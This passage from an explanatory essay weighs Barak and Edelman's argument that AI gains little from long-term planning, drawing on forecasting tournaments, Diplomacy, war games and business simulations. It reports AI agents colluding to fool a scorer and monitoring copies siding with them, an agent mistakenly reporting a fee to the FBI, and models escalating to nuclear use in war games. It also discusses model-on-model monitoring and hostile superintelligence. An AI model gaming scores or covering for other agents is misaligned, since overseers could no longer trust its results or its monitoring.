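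The table also contains evidence for the other side. Chief executives of large companies scored about twice as far above average as those of small ones. Running a large company involves more people and longer plans, so if reasoning mattered less in such jobs, one might expect their chief executives to score lower. Doctors' scores may be high mainly because medical schools select students by grades and tests, whereas companies don't use exams to choose chief executives.

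Leaders can have moderate scores even if every extra point would help them. Suppose that success as a leader and test scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ. Then people whose success is s standard deviations above average have an average test score of

ρ × s

The test scores of chief executives of large companies are 0.85 standard deviations above average. If these executives are about 3 standard deviations above average in success, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 between test scores and success. The rest of their success would come from other things, such as charm, contacts, experience and luck. Few people are exceptional in all of these, so most successful leaders won't have exceptional test scores.

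Suppose an AI scores 10 standard deviations above average on the test and is average in everything else. If the correlation reflects a real effect and the same straight line continues that far, the AI's success would be 2.8 standard deviations above average, nearly level with those chief executives. Nobody knows whether the line continues. The benefit could level off soon after the top of the human range, as Barak and Edelman expect, or grow faster once a system can do things that no person can.

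Data on people can't settle this. A study of couriers who travel on foot might show that knowing the streets matters more than walking quickly, but we would learn little from it about how much a motorbike would help. The army's test also doesn't cover the differences that matter most here, since nobody in the Swedish sample could read all of a large company's email in a morning or attend a thousand meetings at once.

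In a discussion soon after the essay appeared, Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty.

### Small advantages and frequent corrections

One reader replied that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This is a fair objection to a claim of certainty, but their essay claims only that a large advantage is unlikely. The strategy would also have to keep working until the contest was over, and if that took years, rivals could notice it and copy or block it.

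A small advantage can become more decisive as a contest gets longer. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it wins, on average, 19 out of 37 bets on red. Its chance of being ahead is 51 per cent after one bet, about 80 per cent after 1,000 equal bets, and more than 99 per cent after 10,000.

An AI that made slightly better decisions than its rivals could win in the same way. The comparison assumes that the advantage lasts, that no single loss ends the game, and that the rivals keep playing by the same rules. But one failed product can end a small company, and casinos change the rules when they are losing, for example by banning blackjack players who count cards.

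A fast planner can also correct its course often instead of predicting far ahead. Suppose errors double every two days. If a planner reassesses the situation every day, a starting error grows by at most 41 per cent before the planner can correct it. If it reassesses every 20 days, the error can grow about a thousandfold.

This is probably the best reply to the argument from unpredictability, but it has limits. Frequent planning helps an AI only when it has new information. An AI that revises a sales plan every second gains nothing if it receives sales figures only once a week. It also has to be able to change course in time. If a new factory takes two years to build, the AI has to estimate demand at least two years ahead, however quickly it thinks. Some decisions, such as starting a war, are nearly impossible to reverse.

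Because people can correct their plans too, the AI's advantage depends on how much more often it can make useful corrections than people with AI assistants of their own. In a contest between computer networks, it might make thousands of corrections in the time people need for one, but in an election campaign both sides would spend much of their time waiting for the same polls.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

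Forecasting tournaments test whether AI can predict human affairs as well as the weather. A common measure is the Brier score. For a forecast with probability p, it is

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI models and people to predict future events. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute gave "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, a score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. Forecasters would get roughly those scores if they were 91 per cent and 89 per cent sure of their answers, respectively, and right that often. The best models already forecast better than the typical member of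 the public. If the trend continued, the institute expected AI to catch up with the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

These models were trained on far more text than any superforecaster has read, but their forecasts were still less accurate. This supports Barak and Edelman only partly, because the models were improving steadily. Their view will face a harder test after AI catches up. If events are mostly unpredictable, AI's scores should level off not far below those of the best people. If its scores keep falling towards zero, people had been missing much that was predictable.

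An AI system built by the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus in the summer of 2025. Metaculus scores a forecast over the whole time a question is open, so it rewards entrants who respond quickly to news. A machine can review every question every day, so Mantic's result is partly evidence that frequent updates help. It shows little about planning over ten years, because most of the questions concerned the next few months.

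### Diplomacy, war games and vending machines

A strategist has to act as well as predict events. The most thorough test of an AI against people in a game of negotiation is still Meta's 2022 test of Cicero. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances while they fight over Europe. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of people who had played more than once. It updated its plans as messages arrived, so it didn't need a single plan for the whole game.

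In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another two dozen games of Diplomacy with Cicero and concluded that it won through better tactics rather than better communication. People were still better at deceiving and persuading. The result suggests that an AI can win a contest among several people without understanding them especially well. But Diplomacy has fixed rules, a small board and only dozens of moves per game.

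Most newer negotiation experiments pit AI agents against each other. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 120,000 negotiations between them. Agents with a warm manner did well, as warm people often do. Because the agents faced each other, the results show which instructions work but not whether the agents would get the better deal against a skilled human negotiator.

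War games have the same gap. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive when it knew there was a deadline. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on some choices. Nobody won or lost that exercise, so it did not measure how good their decisions were.

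Simulated businesses are closer to the contest that Barak and Edelman imagined. In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge had GPT-4o and 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, run a simulated car company. GPT-4o did better than the best people on most measures, such as profit. But the simulated board fired it sooner than it fired the best students, because its plans left too little room for shocks such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. This is the pattern we would expect from their essay, though it comes from one simulation and a model that is now old.

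Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine business in 2025. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs. The only person who tried the same task ended with $844. However, the model's worst run lost money, and in one run it tried to report a routine $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It failed because it misunderstood its situation and kept acting on the mistake, not because the simulated market was especially hard to predict.

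Later models have been more consistent. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so better models could evidently improve a lot on this task before unpredictability limited them in the way the essay describes.

### Are people with AI assistants a match for it?

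The essay's other main claim is that people with short-term AI could keep up with a long-term AI. Chess gives reason to doubt this. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine regularly beat engines alone, but Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Similarly, in Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors using GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4 alone.

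Leading a company differs from both, because nobody can quickly check whether a long-term decision was right. A person might therefore contribute something the AI lacks, such as the trust of employees and customers. But a chief executive who can read only a small part of what the AI assistants produce must either ignore most of it or let them decide what matters. If they decide, AI would be making much of the strategy even though a person signed the decisions.

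The claim also assumes that the assistants are loyal. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could keep them safe by restricting them to short-term goals or extracting useful parts from an AI with long-term goals. They argue that this could preserve most of the benefit, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, discovering quantum mechanics took centuries of work, but undergraduates can now learn it. Checking works less well for advice about the next ten years, because even a clear explanation doesn't show whether its predictions are true.

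### What the authors think now

Barak's later essays on his blog, Windows on Theory, rely less on the limits of long-term planning. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expects AI to reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years. He argues that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to others. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. In the same way, he thinks people could survive a hostile superintelligence if defenders had enough AI of their own.

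He also doubts that attackers always need more intelligence. In his view, many large attacks, from Pearl Harbor to 9/11, did not advance the attackers' aims, and attackers who calculated better would not have launched them. This suggests that a cleverer attacker might attack less often, though that is little reassurance if the remaining attacks are the ones that would succeed.

By 2026, Barak thought AI could do more. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, and Barak concludes that the model "can conceive and execute long-term plans". In the terms of the 2022 essay, a proof would still count as a short-term product, since mathematicians can check it on its own. But he now also says, much as critics of the earlier essay argued, that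 a side with much greater intelligence could predict its opponent's strategy and use strategies the opponent doesn't know exist.

He doesn't mention the earlier essay there, so it isn't clear whether he has given up its argument or thinks others matter more. He is now reassured mainly by how models behave. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports no very significant scheming or collusion, so people can use models to monitor other models. In July, Barak called the remaining problem "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may misread an instruction or follow it too eagerly but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal.

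Barak has said that two things could change this picture. One is models that pursue the same lasting goals whatever job they are given. The other is deploying AI as one system that everyone talks to and that sees everything, instead of as many agents that have limited information and can check on each other.

He published the July essay the day Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents. The agents' aim of fooling the scorer was closely related to their task, which fits his description of bounded misalignment. But hundreds of agents had worked together against the rules, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that later read their records often took their side. That weakens the case for relying on models to monitor each other, even if none has a long-term plan.

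Edelman now leads work on AI agent security at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024). He doesn't appear to have published a revision of the argument.
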